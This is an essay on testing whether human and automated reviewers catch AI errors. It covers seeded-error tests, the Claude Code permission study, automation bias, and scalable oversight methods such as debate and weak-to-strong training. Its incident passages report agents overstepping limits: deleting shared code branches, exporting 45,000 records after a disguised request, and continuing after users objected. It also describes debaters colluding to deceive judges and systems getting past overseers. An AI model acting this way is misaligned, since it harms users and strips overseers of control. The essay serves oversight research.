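Threat image projection tests airport security screeners' attention while they work. It adds a picture of a weapon, such as a gun or a bomb, to the X-ray image of a real traveller's bag. If the screener flags the bag, the system immediately reveals that the threat was fake and records a hit. If the screener lets the bag through, it records a miss. Many countries require airports to use the system, according to Becker and colleagues. Screeners whose monthly score falls below a set standard must take remedial training.

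The score measures how screeners perform on an ordinary shift, which an exam can't measure. But chance makes a single month's score imprecise. A screener who catches 40 of 50 fake weapons in a month scores 80 percent, but her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 67 to 89 percent. A manager should probably look at several months of scores before sending her for training.

The fake weapons may also make screeners better at finding real ones. Becker and colleagues had 102 students search for a T among Ls, with a T in 10 percent of the displays. When they added 50 displays that each contained a T, and told students afterwards where it was, the students found more of the Ts in the normal displays. Another experiment suggested that the feedback wasn't essential. The students searched better because targets seemed more common.

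This benefit has limits. When students had to look for both Ts and Os, they improved most on whichever letter the extra displays contained more often. Eye tracking showed that they had become better at directing their eyes to things that looked like the planted letter, but didn't inspect more of the display. If real screeners respond in the same way, a library full of pistols will make them good at finding pistols but may do little to help them find a new kind of bomb. Their scores would then overstate how well they detect threats that the library leaves out.

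Governments generally keep the scores secret, but undercover tests have produced alarming results. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites miss rates for baggage screeners as high as 95 percent. That figure comes from a 2015 ABC News report that undercover US Department of Homeland Security investigators got fake weapons and explosives through checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts. In one case, an investigator set off an alarm, but the officer who patted him down didn't find the fake bomb taped to his back.

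A screener could score well on projected images and still work at a checkpoint that fails these tests, because the images test only whether someone can recognize a threat on an X-ray. The investigators tested the whole checkpoint, including body scanners and pat-downs, and they knew how it worked. Seventy attempts by people looking for weaknesses don't show how often an ordinary smuggler would succeed, but a determined attacker would look for weaknesses too. An organization that plants errors to test the people who review its AI's work also needs occasional tests of the whole review process, run by people who know how it works, look for weaknesses, and don't answer to the reviewers' managers.

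### Pilots who rarely fly by hand

A person can be attentive and still have lost the skill to step in. Airline pilots are a good test case because autopilots have flown most of each flight for decades. In a 2016 study by Andreas Haslbeck and Hans-Juergen Hoermann, 126 airline pilots flew an approach by hand in a simulator. Those with less recent practice, such as long-haul pilots who make few landings, tended to fly less precisely. The study compared different pilots at one time, so age or career choices may explain some of the gap.

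In a 2014 study, the NASA researcher Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and found that the pilots' handling of the controls had held up fairly well. The pilots had more trouble with mental work, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display or recognizing that an instrument had failed. This is bad news for AI oversight, which is almost entirely mental work.

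In 2013 the FAA rightly encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand when conditions allowed. Three years later the US transportation department's inspector general found that the agency was poorly placed to know how often pilots did so.

### Colonoscopy with the AI switched off

The most discussed evidence about AI and skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can mark suspicious spots on the screen. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the introduction with those done without AI in the three months after.

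Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of 795 patients before and in 22.4 percent of 648 patients after. The 95 percent confidence interval for the fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The fall remained after adjustment for the patients' age and sex.

However, the study had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI, so something else that changed that winter could have caused the fall. For example, Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which allowed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. They did 1,382 examinations in the second period, counting those with AI, compared with 795 in the first. The doctors may have been busier, or the new patients may have had fewer adenomas. Detection rates also fell the most at the centres where they had been highest,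 which could partly be a return to normal after an unusually good few months.

The results with AI switched on are also puzzling. Doctors using the system found adenomas in 25.3 percent of patients, down from 28.4 percent before they started using it. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the loss of skill may have made AI look more helpful in earlier trials than it was, because the doctors in the comparison groups had also been using AI. But if AI helps doctors, a difference in the patients seems at least as likely to explain the lower rate.

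Even if the effect is real, "deskilling" may be the wrong word. Doctors with an average of 27.6 years of experience probably don't forget in three months how to recognize an adenoma. They may have become used to waiting for the system to mark one, and searched less actively when it was off. That would be a problem of attention, which might be easier to reverse than a loss of skill. In a reply to van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) and other critics, Budzyń and two co-authors called their work "hypothesis-generating" and asked for proper trials.

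A larger study, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025), followed 4,712 patients over three years at a single centre that had installed AI in half of its examination rooms. It found no decline in detection without AI, and doctors who had been good at finding adenomas maintained a higher rate. This study also lacked a group of doctors without access to AI, and one centre may not be typical. But it lasted much longer than the Polish one, so the evidence so far doesn't show that AI generally makes experienced doctors worse.

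A hospital can measure this itself. In their letter, van de Sande and colleagues argue that doctors may be shifting their effort to other parts of the job, which is harmless as long as they can still cope when the AI is missing or wrong. They recommend tracking performance with and without AI separately, and scheduling regular practice with the AI off. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* makes a similar proposal for knowledge workers.

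Practising without AI on real patients can mean missing adenomas. Calafiore (2026), in *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels*, reports on a study of more than 334,000 colonoscopies at US veterans' hospitals, which did have a comparison group. Detection rose from 50.7 to 54.9 percent at hospitals that received an AI device, and fell from 51.8 to 51.1 percent at the others. If the device caused the whole 4.9-point difference between these changes, switching it off for 1,000 patients would mean missing adenomas in about 49 of them. Practising on recorded examinations or simulators would avoid this, though doctors may search a recording more carefully than they search patients during a routine week.

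The doctor's skill still matters when the device is on. In the veterans' study, the device didn't increase detection of sessile serrated lesions, another kind of growth that can become cancerous, so finding those still depended on the doctor.

Trainees may be at greater risk than these experienced doctors. Bainbridge reported a concern that automated plants were relying on people who had learned to run them by hand, and that later generations wouldn't have those skills. According to Calafiore, an editorial on the veterans' study raises the same worry about new endoscopists, who could come to depend on the device, which would hide their lack of skill until they had to work without it. A training programme could guard against this by requiring trainees to reach a set detection rate on their own before using the device.

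## Measuring how many errors human reviewers catch

*The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) argues that organizations should replace "nominal human-in-the-loop claims" with explicit tests of reviewing power. The most direct is a seeded-error test, which measures reviewers' catch rate by planting known errors in their normal work and counting how many they catch. Airports test their screeners this way with fake weapons.

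### Choosing and planting the errors

Past incidents are a good source of errors to plant. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes several from the company's internal log. In one, an AI agent misread an instruction and deleted branches of code from a shared server. Anthropic lists four possible causes of such actions: an agent may be overeager, misjudge what its action will affect, obey instructions that an attacker has hidden in a file or web page, or pursue a goal of its own. A test should include all four, even those that haven't caused an incident yet.

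The mix of planted errors matters because some are much easier to spot than others. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with a coding agent. In a third of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that passed the automatic checks. Participants found and fixed 28 of these 71 defects, or 39 percent, but the rate was 8 percent for one task and 75 percent for another. An employer could greatly raise or lower its catch rate by choosing which of these defects to plant, so it should publish the types it used and report a separate rate for each.

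Some errors don't show in the output. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) describes a biology lab that asked an agent to calculate how fast a group of fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The agent should have averaged the speeds of all the flies, but it used one fly to represent the group, and by luck its answer was close enough to pass. A reviewer who checked only the numbers would have approved a method that could fail on the next batch of flies. Some of the planted errors should therefore be faulty methods that happen to produce correct answers.

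Errors should also be about as rare in the test as in real life, because people miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. This is hard to arrange because planting errors makes them more common. If 1 percent of files contain a real error and the tester plants errors in another 1 percent, reviewers meet twice as many as before and may become more alert. If they do, the measured catch rate applies only while the test continues, which is a good reason to run it permanently.

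Reviewers can know that tests take place, but they shouldn't know when, or be able to recognize a planted file by its format. Dissanayake and colleagues found that participants caught 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after a task the agent had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so it is very uncertain, but testers would be wise not to plant errors just after an outage.

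A planted error must not do damage if the reviewer misses it. If the tester changes only the text on the reviewer's screen, a reviewer who approves a dangerous command will run the original harmless one. A benefits agency could use invented claimants so nobody loses money. When a reviewer stops a planted error, someone should tell her it was a test before she alerts the security team.

The score should depend on what reviewers do, because they can notice an error and still go along with it. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* tested trainee radiologists on breast images paired with AI risk estimates, some of them misleading. In 19.4 percent of the cases they categorized correctly despite a misleading estimate, they still changed the patient's treatment plan to follow the estimate.

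The tester should report false alarms along with the catch rate, since a reviewer can easily improve one by making the other worse. This trade-off was large in Anthropic's tests of an automated check for its coding agent, Claude Code. A separate AI model reviews the agent's commands in place of the user. Its fast first stage, which errs on the side of blocking, missed 6.6 percent of real overeager actions and wrongly blocked 8.5 percent of ordinary ones. Adding a slower second stage cut false alarms to 0.4 percent but raised misses to 17 percent.

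Reviewers also can't catch errors that never reach them. According to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), less than 0.01 percent of AI agent activity reaches dedicated human safety review. The paper therefore proposes planting flaws across all of the agents' activity and measuring the share that neither AI monitors nor people catch. If the monitors pass 60 percent of planted flaws on to reviewers, and the reviewers stop 90 percent of those, the company catches 54 percent of the planted flaws. It could still truthfully report that its reviewers catch 90 percent of the flaws they see.

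Companies can use real defects to check whether the planted ones were realistic. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) suggests that companies log whether people find each defect during review, after it, or once the work is in use. If reviewers catch 90 percent of planted errors but half of the known real defects are found only after review, the planted errors were probably too easy.

### How many errors to plant

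Suppose a reviewer stops every planted error. If her true catch rate is c, and each error gives her a separate chance to succeed or fail, the probability of a perfect score on n errors is cⁿ. To claim with 95 percent confidence that c is above 90 percent, the test has to be long enough that someone with a catch rate of only 90 percent would have at most a 5 percent chance of a perfect score:

0.9ⁿ ≤ 0.05

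n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(0.9) = 28.4

So the test needs 29 planted errors. For a catch rate above 99 percent, the same calculation gives 298.1, which rounds up to 299. Dividing 3 by the miss rate that the tester wants to rule out gives approximate answers of 30 and 300.

If the reviewer misses one error, the tester has to add the probability of exactly one miss, n(1 − c)cⁿ⁻¹, to the left side, and the test gets longer:

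| Catch rate to support | Errors needed with no misses | With one miss | With two misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 90% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| Above 95% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| Above 99% | 299 | 473 | 628 |

The tester has to choose the column in advance. An employer that planted 29 errors, saw one go undetected, and then kept planting more until the results looked good would be changing the test after seeing the outcome.

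Short tests often fail good reviewers. Someone who catches 95 percent of errors has only a 23 percent chance of catching all 29 in a test (0.95²⁹), so about three times out of four the test would fail to show that her catch rate is above 90 percent. A longer test that allows some misses is fairer. Catching 380 of 400 planted errors, the pass mark in the hypothetical guardrail for AI developers, supports a true catch rate above about 93 percent.

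The formula assumes the errors are independent. Twenty-nine copies of the same bug are closer to one test than to 29, because a reviewer who doesn't recognize the first copy probably won't recognize the others.

High catch rates also take a lot of work to demonstrate. Planting 299 errors at a rate of one in 100 files requires 29,900 files. At two minutes each, that is about 1,000 hours of review, or half a year's work for one person. A team could share the work, but the result would then be the team's average, which can be high even if one member is careless. To support a rate above 99.9 percent, reviewers would have to catch 2,995 planted errors without a miss, so seeded-error tests can show that reviewers are good but can rarely show that they are nearly perfect.

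### One dangerous command for each of 1,053 testers

*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a test that spread the work across 1,053 professional testers. Anthropic hired them through a research vendor, and they knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it was measuring. Claude Code's usual safeguard had been to ask the user's permission before it ran a command. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, though approving it did nothing dangerous.

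The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6 percent. The automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent. Anthropic also reports that the check blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, while testers stopped only 6 that the check allowed. The other numbers follow by subtraction:

| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester stopped it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
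| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring approval from both the tester and the check would have stopped 943 commands, only 6 more than the check alone. The testers stopped just 5 percent of the commands that the check let through, a smaller share than they stopped overall.

Chance can't explain much of this. The standard error of a proportion p from n cases is √(p(1 − p)/n), which here is √(0.136 × 0.864 / 1,053), or about 1.06 percentage points. A 95 percent confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, from about 11.5 to 15.7 percent.

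The testers also got worse during a session, stopping about 17 percent of dangerous commands early on but about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. The automated check didn't get worse. Part of the testers' decline could arise because people who click through quickly are more likely to reach a fiftieth prompt, but the decline also fits what psychologists know about people missing more during long, uneventful watching.

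The testers were working in a practice environment with nothing of their own to lose, and a developer might look harder at a command that could erase her own project. But the testers also knew that someone was evaluating them, and the command was obvious, so it is hard to say which effect is larger. Each person saw only one dangerous command, so the study can't distinguish between everyone being careful about one time in seven and a seventh of people always being careful. In the second case, an employer could choose better reviewers.

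Anthropic was also testing its own product, and it published the result in the announcement that made the automated check the default. It had a commercial reason to prefer this result, since it reports that business users who adopt the check complete about 25 percent more code changes. The gap is too big for a slight bias to explain, as the testers would have had to do more than six times better to match the check. But "clearly dangerous" commands should be the easiest for the check to catch. Its 17 percent miss rate on real overeager actions comes from an earlier Anthropic test of only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 29 percent. The August comparison also lacks a false-alarm rate for the testers. An independent group could repeat the study with its own commands and count how many harmless ones people refuse.

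Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3 percent of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those with the automated check. This is weaker evidence because users chose their own mode, and those doing riskier work may have preferred to approve actions themselves. Another limitation is that an AI model graded the harm.

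### Why approval and interruption rates mislead

Claude Code's users approve 97 percent of permission prompts, which Anthropic takes as a sign that many of them click without reading. The experiment supports that, but the approval rate alone doesn't. Suppose two offices each review 10,000 commands, 300 of them harmful, and each approves 97 percent. The first office rejects exactly the 300 harmful commands. The second rejects 300 commands at random and stops about 9 of the harmful ones.

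A low override rate can still prove that review is failing, if someone has measured how often the machine is wrong. Reviewers can't catch more errors than they override, so

catch rate ≤ override rate / error rate

If 2 percent of outputs are wrong and reviewers override 0.1 percent, they catch at most 5 percent of the errors. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) uses the same reasoning to argue that an operator who never overrides a machine with a known error rate isn't reviewing. A high override rate doesn't show that reviewers catch errors, because they may be overriding correct outputs.

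The approval rate also leaves out actions that never produced a prompt. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission checks switched off, and about half of active command-line users had written a rule that let some commands run without a prompt.

When Claude Code presents a whole plan, users reject it 39 percent of the time. They probably read plans more carefully than single commands, but they may also reject a safe plan because they want a different design. Nobody planted dangerous plans to see how many users would reject them.

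Interruption rates are just as ambiguous. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) found that new users let Claude Code run without any approvals in roughly 20 percent of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions did so in over 40 percent. But the experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9 percent of turns (stretches of work by the agent) compared with 5 percent for new users. Anthropic plausibly interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in, but acknowledges that experienced users may have harder tasks.

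People's reasons for interrupting an agent don't settle how many errors they catch. In 32 percent of interruptions, they were supplying missing technical context or corrections. In 17 percent, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7 percent the user already had enough help to continue alone. Among Anthropic's own staff, interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 while the agent's success on the hardest tasks doubled, so a falling intervention rate can be a good sign.

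Reviewers' confidence is also a poor measure of how many errors they catch. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants missed 43 hidden defects, and in 34 of those cases they rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5. Time spent was more informative. Participants averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't. They also spent a smaller share of their time typing when they succeeded, so rating reviewers by keystrokes might underrate the best ones.

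### Adding a person to an accurate machine

Anthropic's testers added almost nothing to the automated check, and research on people working with AI suggests that this isn't unusual. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and both together. It compared them using Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the spread of individual scores. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than people or AI alone, whichever did better (g = −0.23, 95 percent confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

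In more than 95 percent of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input, as many control conditions require. The combination beat both the person and the AI when people were better at the task (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). In one set of experiments on detecting fake hotel reviews, the AI was 73 percent accurate, people were 55 percent accurate, and the two together reached 69 percent. On bird photographs, the AI's accuracy was again 73 percent, but people scored 81 percent alone and 90 percent with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

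These experiments ended in 2023 and mostly involved older kinds of AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the exercise for generative AI with 420 papers and found the same pattern. Human-AI combinations did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the person or the AI did better alone (g = −0.35). AI agents did nearly all the searching and data extraction, and the researchers checked only samples of 30 papers at each stage. Only 171 of the 1,955 results included a test of the AI alone, so the negative figure is based on much less data than the total suggests.

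If this pattern holds, a person with a veto will tend to lower average accuracy as AI gets better than its reviewers. But the averages come mostly from ordinary tasks, and a reviewer who spoils ten good answers but stops one disaster is still well worth having. The meta-analyses can't show whether reviewers stop disasters, so an organization still needs its own seeded-error test.

### What happens when the AI's advice is wrong

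The usual explanation for these losses is automation bias. The radiologist Thomas Dratsch and colleagues tested it in 2023 with 27 radiologists and 50 mammograms, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America. The radiologists had to assign each image to a standard category after seeing a suggestion that supposedly came from an AI system. The first 10 suggestions were all correct. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* gives the share of images that each group categorized correctly:

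| Experience of radiologists | Correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists got more than half of these images wrong. The AI was simulated, and a real system that was wrong in 12 of 40 cases would be unusually bad. The table doesn't show how the radiologists would have done without a suggestion.

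A later pilot study by Yan Chen and colleagues at the University of Nottingham did include that comparison, though with only 10 readers. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that the readers examined mammograms unaided and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI tool. When the AI failed to mark a cancer, the median reader's detection rate fell from 71 to 39 percent. But when it marked something harmless, readers cleared the images more often than they had unaided.

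Other experiments found that false alarms do mislead people. In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, a chest X-ray study, false positives rose from 51.4 percent without AI to between 80.5 and 86.0 percent when the AI wrongly reported an abnormality. Misses rose from 2.7 percent to between 20.7 and 33.0 percent when it wrongly reported none. The ranges cover different ways of presenting the AI's results, which made some difference. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, from 2025, found that false alarms strongly influenced inexperienced readers but did not influence very experienced ones, though the study had only nine readers.

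Whatever effect false alarms have, reviewers seemed more likely to miss an error when the AI didn't flag it in both studies that tested this. A company that uses one AI model to flag problems in another's work should therefore plant errors that the first model fails to flag. Testing reviewers only on flagged items would miss the situation in which they are most likely to fail.

### Drop the approvals, move them or improve them

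If people are the weaker safeguard, one response is to stop requiring their approval. Anthropic argued in February that rules requiring people to approve every action would create friction "without necessarily producing safety benefits". Its August study supports this for routine commands, suggesting that they can be safe without a person's approval, but gives much weaker support for removing people from decisions in general. Anthropic still recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

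*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) describes an agent at a financial firm that exported 45,000 customer records, without human approval, after receiving a request worded as routine administration. Defenders of approval can cite this case, but a prompt would have helped only if someone had read it and become suspicious of a request designed to look ordinary. A limit on the number of records per export would have worked without anyone's attention. In the same collection of incidents, when agents had less autonomy and people failed to prevent harm, the most common reason was that the agent continued after the user objected. Those users needed a working way to stop the agent more than they needed another prompt.

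*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) makes a stronger case for keeping people involved while an agent works. It argues that testers can't list in advance everything a flexible agent might do, and that checking its output afterwards misses some errors. Both points are right, and they show that agents need supervision during the work. But they don't show that people can provide it, and automated checks can also run in real time.

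A second response is to have people decide on goals, plans and permissions rather than individual commands. Passi and Singh call this "steering", and want it combined with monitoring and later audits. Unlike approval, a limit on which files an agent can open still works when the user has stopped paying attention. There are also far fewer plans than commands, so people have time to read them. But an agent can depart from a good plan while carrying it out, as the fruit fly agent did, so people who approve only plans need another way to detect this.

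The third response is to improve the review itself. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends auditing a sample of the cases in which reviewers agreed with the machine. It also recommends having reviewers judge each case before they see the machine's answer, as Sterz and colleagues also suggest. Both ideas are sensible, but a good design may not make reviewers more accurate. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues redesigned the screen people use to check a web-browsing agent's work. Their 12 participants found errors faster but were not meaningfully more accurate, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right.

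Giving reviewers less to check may work better than giving them a better interface. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave experts 20 minutes to oversee an AI system that had graded 82 exam answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check everything and found this ineffective and frustrating. They were happier concentrating on borderline cases or the AI's known weaknesses, though the workshops didn't measure whether they caught more errors that way.

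Feedback may also help reviewers catch more errors. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants resolved 28 percent of hidden defects in the first round and 51 percent in the second, after seeing how their first solutions had performed. Practice may explain part of the gain, but a permanent seeded-error test would provide both practice and feedback.

For coding agents, the evidence favours automating routine approvals and keeping human approval for the few irreversible actions. Anthropic estimated in February that only 0.8 percent of its agents' actions were irreversible. An AI model made that estimate, so it may be off, but if it is roughly right, a person supervising 1,000 actions would face about 8 prompts and could spend several minutes on each. Nearly all of those 8 would still be harmless, so the person's attention might fade. This approach would also need a reliable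 way to identify irreversible actions before they happen.

A company could compare the alternatives by dividing its developers at random into three groups: one that approves every command, one that approves only plans, and one that approves only irreversible actions. The automated check would run for everyone. The company would plant the same few hundred flaws in each group's work, some visible in the plan and some only in the commands, and compare how many flaws got through and how much safe work people blocked. If the first group let through as many flaws as the others, there would be little reason to promise customers that a person approves everything.

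## Checking work that the overseer cannot judge unaided

A seeded-error test needs someone who knows the right answer. A benefits agency can plant an invented claimant because it knows what the file should say, and Anthropic could score its testers because it knew the command was dangerous. But AI now does work that few people can assess, such as very long mathematical proofs, and may soon do work that nobody can. Researchers call the methods for supervising such work "scalable oversight".

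A tester could plant errors in this work, for example by changing a plus sign to a minus sign in a proof that nobody fully understands. But finding the changed sign shows only that reviewers can catch errors simple enough for a person to invent. If a reviewer objects to a different line, nobody can tell whether she has found a real mistake.

### Sandwiching

One solution is to test an oversight method on questions that are too hard for the overseers but not for experts. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) traces this approach, called "sandwiching", to Ajeya Cotra in 2021. The model is sandwiched between non-experts, who supervise it, and experts, who know more than it does and grade the result afterwards.

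Suppose 50 people with no legal training use a model to answer 200 questions about tenancy law. They can ask it to explain itself, to quote the statute or to answer the same question in different words, but they can't consult a lawyer. When they have finished, lawyers grade the answers, with these invented results:

| Who answers | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Non-experts alone | 45% |
| Model alone | 70% |
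| Non-experts supervising the model | 80% |
| Lawyers | 92% |

The supervision has closed 10 of the 22 percentage points between the model's score and the lawyers' score. If the non-experts and the model had scored 68 percent together, the supervision would have made the answers worse, which tends to happen when a person has the final say over a more accurate machine.

The result is evidence about a supervision method, which a company might then use on questions that no lawyer can answer. But the company has to assume that the method works as well on those questions, and sandwiching can't test that assumption. The test also requires experts who are better than the model, so as models improve, researchers can run it in fewer subjects, and the remaining ones may be the least like the work that worries people.

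### Debate and critique

In an AI debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two systems argue for opposing answers and a judge decides which is right. The hope is that the judge won't have to check the whole argument. Suppose one system says that a 300-page bridge design is safe and the other says it isn't. The second has to say where the problem is, so it points to a calculation on page 212. The first defends the calculation, and they argue until their disagreement narrows to a single line, where a figure may be in the wrong units. An engineer who had no time to read 300 pages can check that line. Critique is a simpler version, in which one system looks for flaws in an answer and the judge decides whether they are real.

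*The Oversight Game* (2025) summarizes a theoretical argument for debate. If both debaters play perfectly, a judge who can do only quick checks can correctly answer any question in PSPACE. This is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, though it might need an astronomical amount of time.

Real debaters don't play perfectly, and *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) warns that advanced systems might work together to deceive the judge. It adds that some positions may be easier to argue for whether or not they are true. In the bridge example, the method fails if the second system doesn't notice the wrong units or has some reason not to mention them.

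*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) describes an experiment that recorded judges' beliefs both before and after a debate, because a correct verdict alone might show only that the judge already knew the answer. People's accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent. If debate had no effect, a change this large would happen by chance about 3 percent of the time. Judges who had been less confident benefited more. But people were still wrong in about 42 percent of cases after the debate, which is far too often for a safeguard.

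AI judges that were weaker than the debaters didn't improve. This is a problem for companies that want to use cheap models in place of slow, expensive human judges. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* reported a more favourable result on a different task. Its judges saw a problem, one proposed answer and a critic's argument, and their verdicts served as rewards for training the model that had answered. Deciding whether one answer survives a specific objection may be easier than choosing between two persuasive speeches, but the experiments differ in too many ways to be sure.

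When people use verdicts for training, the judge doesn't always have to be right, but honesty has to pay better than lying. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* (2025) offers a way to measure this. Let p be the probability that the judge gives to the true answer, with the rest going to the false one. The benchmark takes the squared distance between the judge's verdict and a completely wrong verdict, then subtracts the squared distance from a completely right one:

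advantage of honesty = 2p² − 2(1 − p)² = 4p − 2

If the judge gives the true answer a probability of 0.7, honesty has an advantage of 0.8. At 0.5 it has none, and at 0.4 the advantage is −0.4, so training would teach the model to lie. The benchmark also relates this advantage to the debaters' capability, so that researchers can estimate whether honesty will keep its advantage when models are stronger. A downward trend would be a useful warning, but an upward trend would be less reassuring because the data can come only from questions whose answers somebody knows.

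### A weak teacher and a strong student

People will also have to train models that know more than they do. Weak-to-strong tests, which Collin Burns and colleagues introduced in 2023, use a weaker AI model as a stand-in for the human. The weaker model labels examples, some of them wrongly, and researchers train a stronger model on those labels. The researchers know the correct labels, so they can see whether the stronger model has copied the weaker model's mistakes.

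Suppose the teacher gets 60 percent of questions right. A copy of the strong model trained on correct labels gets 90 percent, and one trained on the teacher's labels gets 78. Then

share of the gap recovered = (78 − 60) / (90 − 60) = 60 percent

A student can do better than its teacher if it already has the relevant knowledge and the labels mainly show it what kind of answer people want. If the student learned to imitate the teacher exactly, it would score 60 percent, the same as the teacher.

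One weakness of this test is that a small model's mistakes may not resemble a person's. Small models may make scattered mistakes that a student can learn to ignore, whereas people tend to make the same mistakes as each other, and a student might learn those very well because they are consistent. An average score also doesn't show which questions the student still gets wrong, and these could be the ones where a mistake does the most harm.

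### What happens as the gap widens

By 2024 researchers had already tested when weak models can judge strong ones. According to *The Oversight Game*, they found that it works in some conditions but breaks down when the difference in ability is too large. Engels and colleagues tried to put numbers on this. They had AI models play four games in which one side tries to get past an overseer, and rated both sides with the Elo system from chess:

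probability that the overseer wins = 1 / (1 + 10^((S − O) / 400))

S is the supervised system's rating in that game and O is the overseer's. If the ratings are equal, the overseer wins half the time. An overseer 400 points behind wins one game in eleven.

These ratings depend on the game, so an overseer with less general ability can still win if the game favours overseers. Debate was the most promising of the four games. Better models were better judges but hardly any better at misleading a judge. When the supervised system's general ability was 400 points above the overseer's, Engels and colleagues estimated that oversight would succeed 51.7 percent of the time in debate and between 9 and 14 percent of the time in the other three games. All four rates fell further for stronger systems.

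Engels and colleagues point out that safety standards elsewhere are much stricter. For example, the United States wants the chance of damage to a nuclear reactor's core to be below 1 in 10,000 per year. That figure isn't directly comparable with a success rate in a game, but a safeguard that fails almost half the time wouldn't meet any such standard. The models in these games are well behind those of late 2026, and playing a part in a game differs from real work, so the direction of the result is more informative than the exact percentages.

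One proposal for handling a wide gap is to cross it in steps. People trust a weak model to oversee a slightly stronger one. If that goes well, they trust the second model to oversee a third, and so on. Every step has to succeed, so the probability that the whole chain works is the product of the probabilities that each step succeeds, given that the earlier ones did.

In a hypothetical example, the strongest system has 800 points more general ability than the first overseer. Each point of general ability adds one point to a model's rating in either role, but overseeing is easier, so any model rates 600 points higher as an overseer than as a system trying to get past one. In a direct contest, the strongest system would then be rated 200 points above the overseer.

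| Number of steps | Chance that each step succeeds | Chance that all succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24% | 24% |
| 2 | 76% | 58% |
| 4 | 91% | 68% |
| 10 | 95% | 61% |
| 20 | 96% | 46% |

Four steps are much better than one because each overseer faces a system only slightly stronger than itself. With 20 steps, there are too many chances to fail. The example gives overseers a large advantage, but even the best plan fails about one time in three. Without that advantage, each step would fail more than half the time.

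### Seventeen million lines

Machine-checked proof avoids the gap, because the overseer doesn't have to be as clever as the system. On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge works at Anthropic and found the proof with the company's model Claude, as the newsletter Understanding AI reported that month. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Reading it at five seconds a line would take about 12 years of full-time work. On 21 November, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct.

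*What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) explains that a formal proof is one that has been checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. In Lean, a small program called the kernel does this. It checks only whether the rules allow each step, not whether the idea is plausible or the author reliable, and it rejects the proof if any step breaks the rules. Tedium doesn't affect its checking, as it can a human reviewer's.

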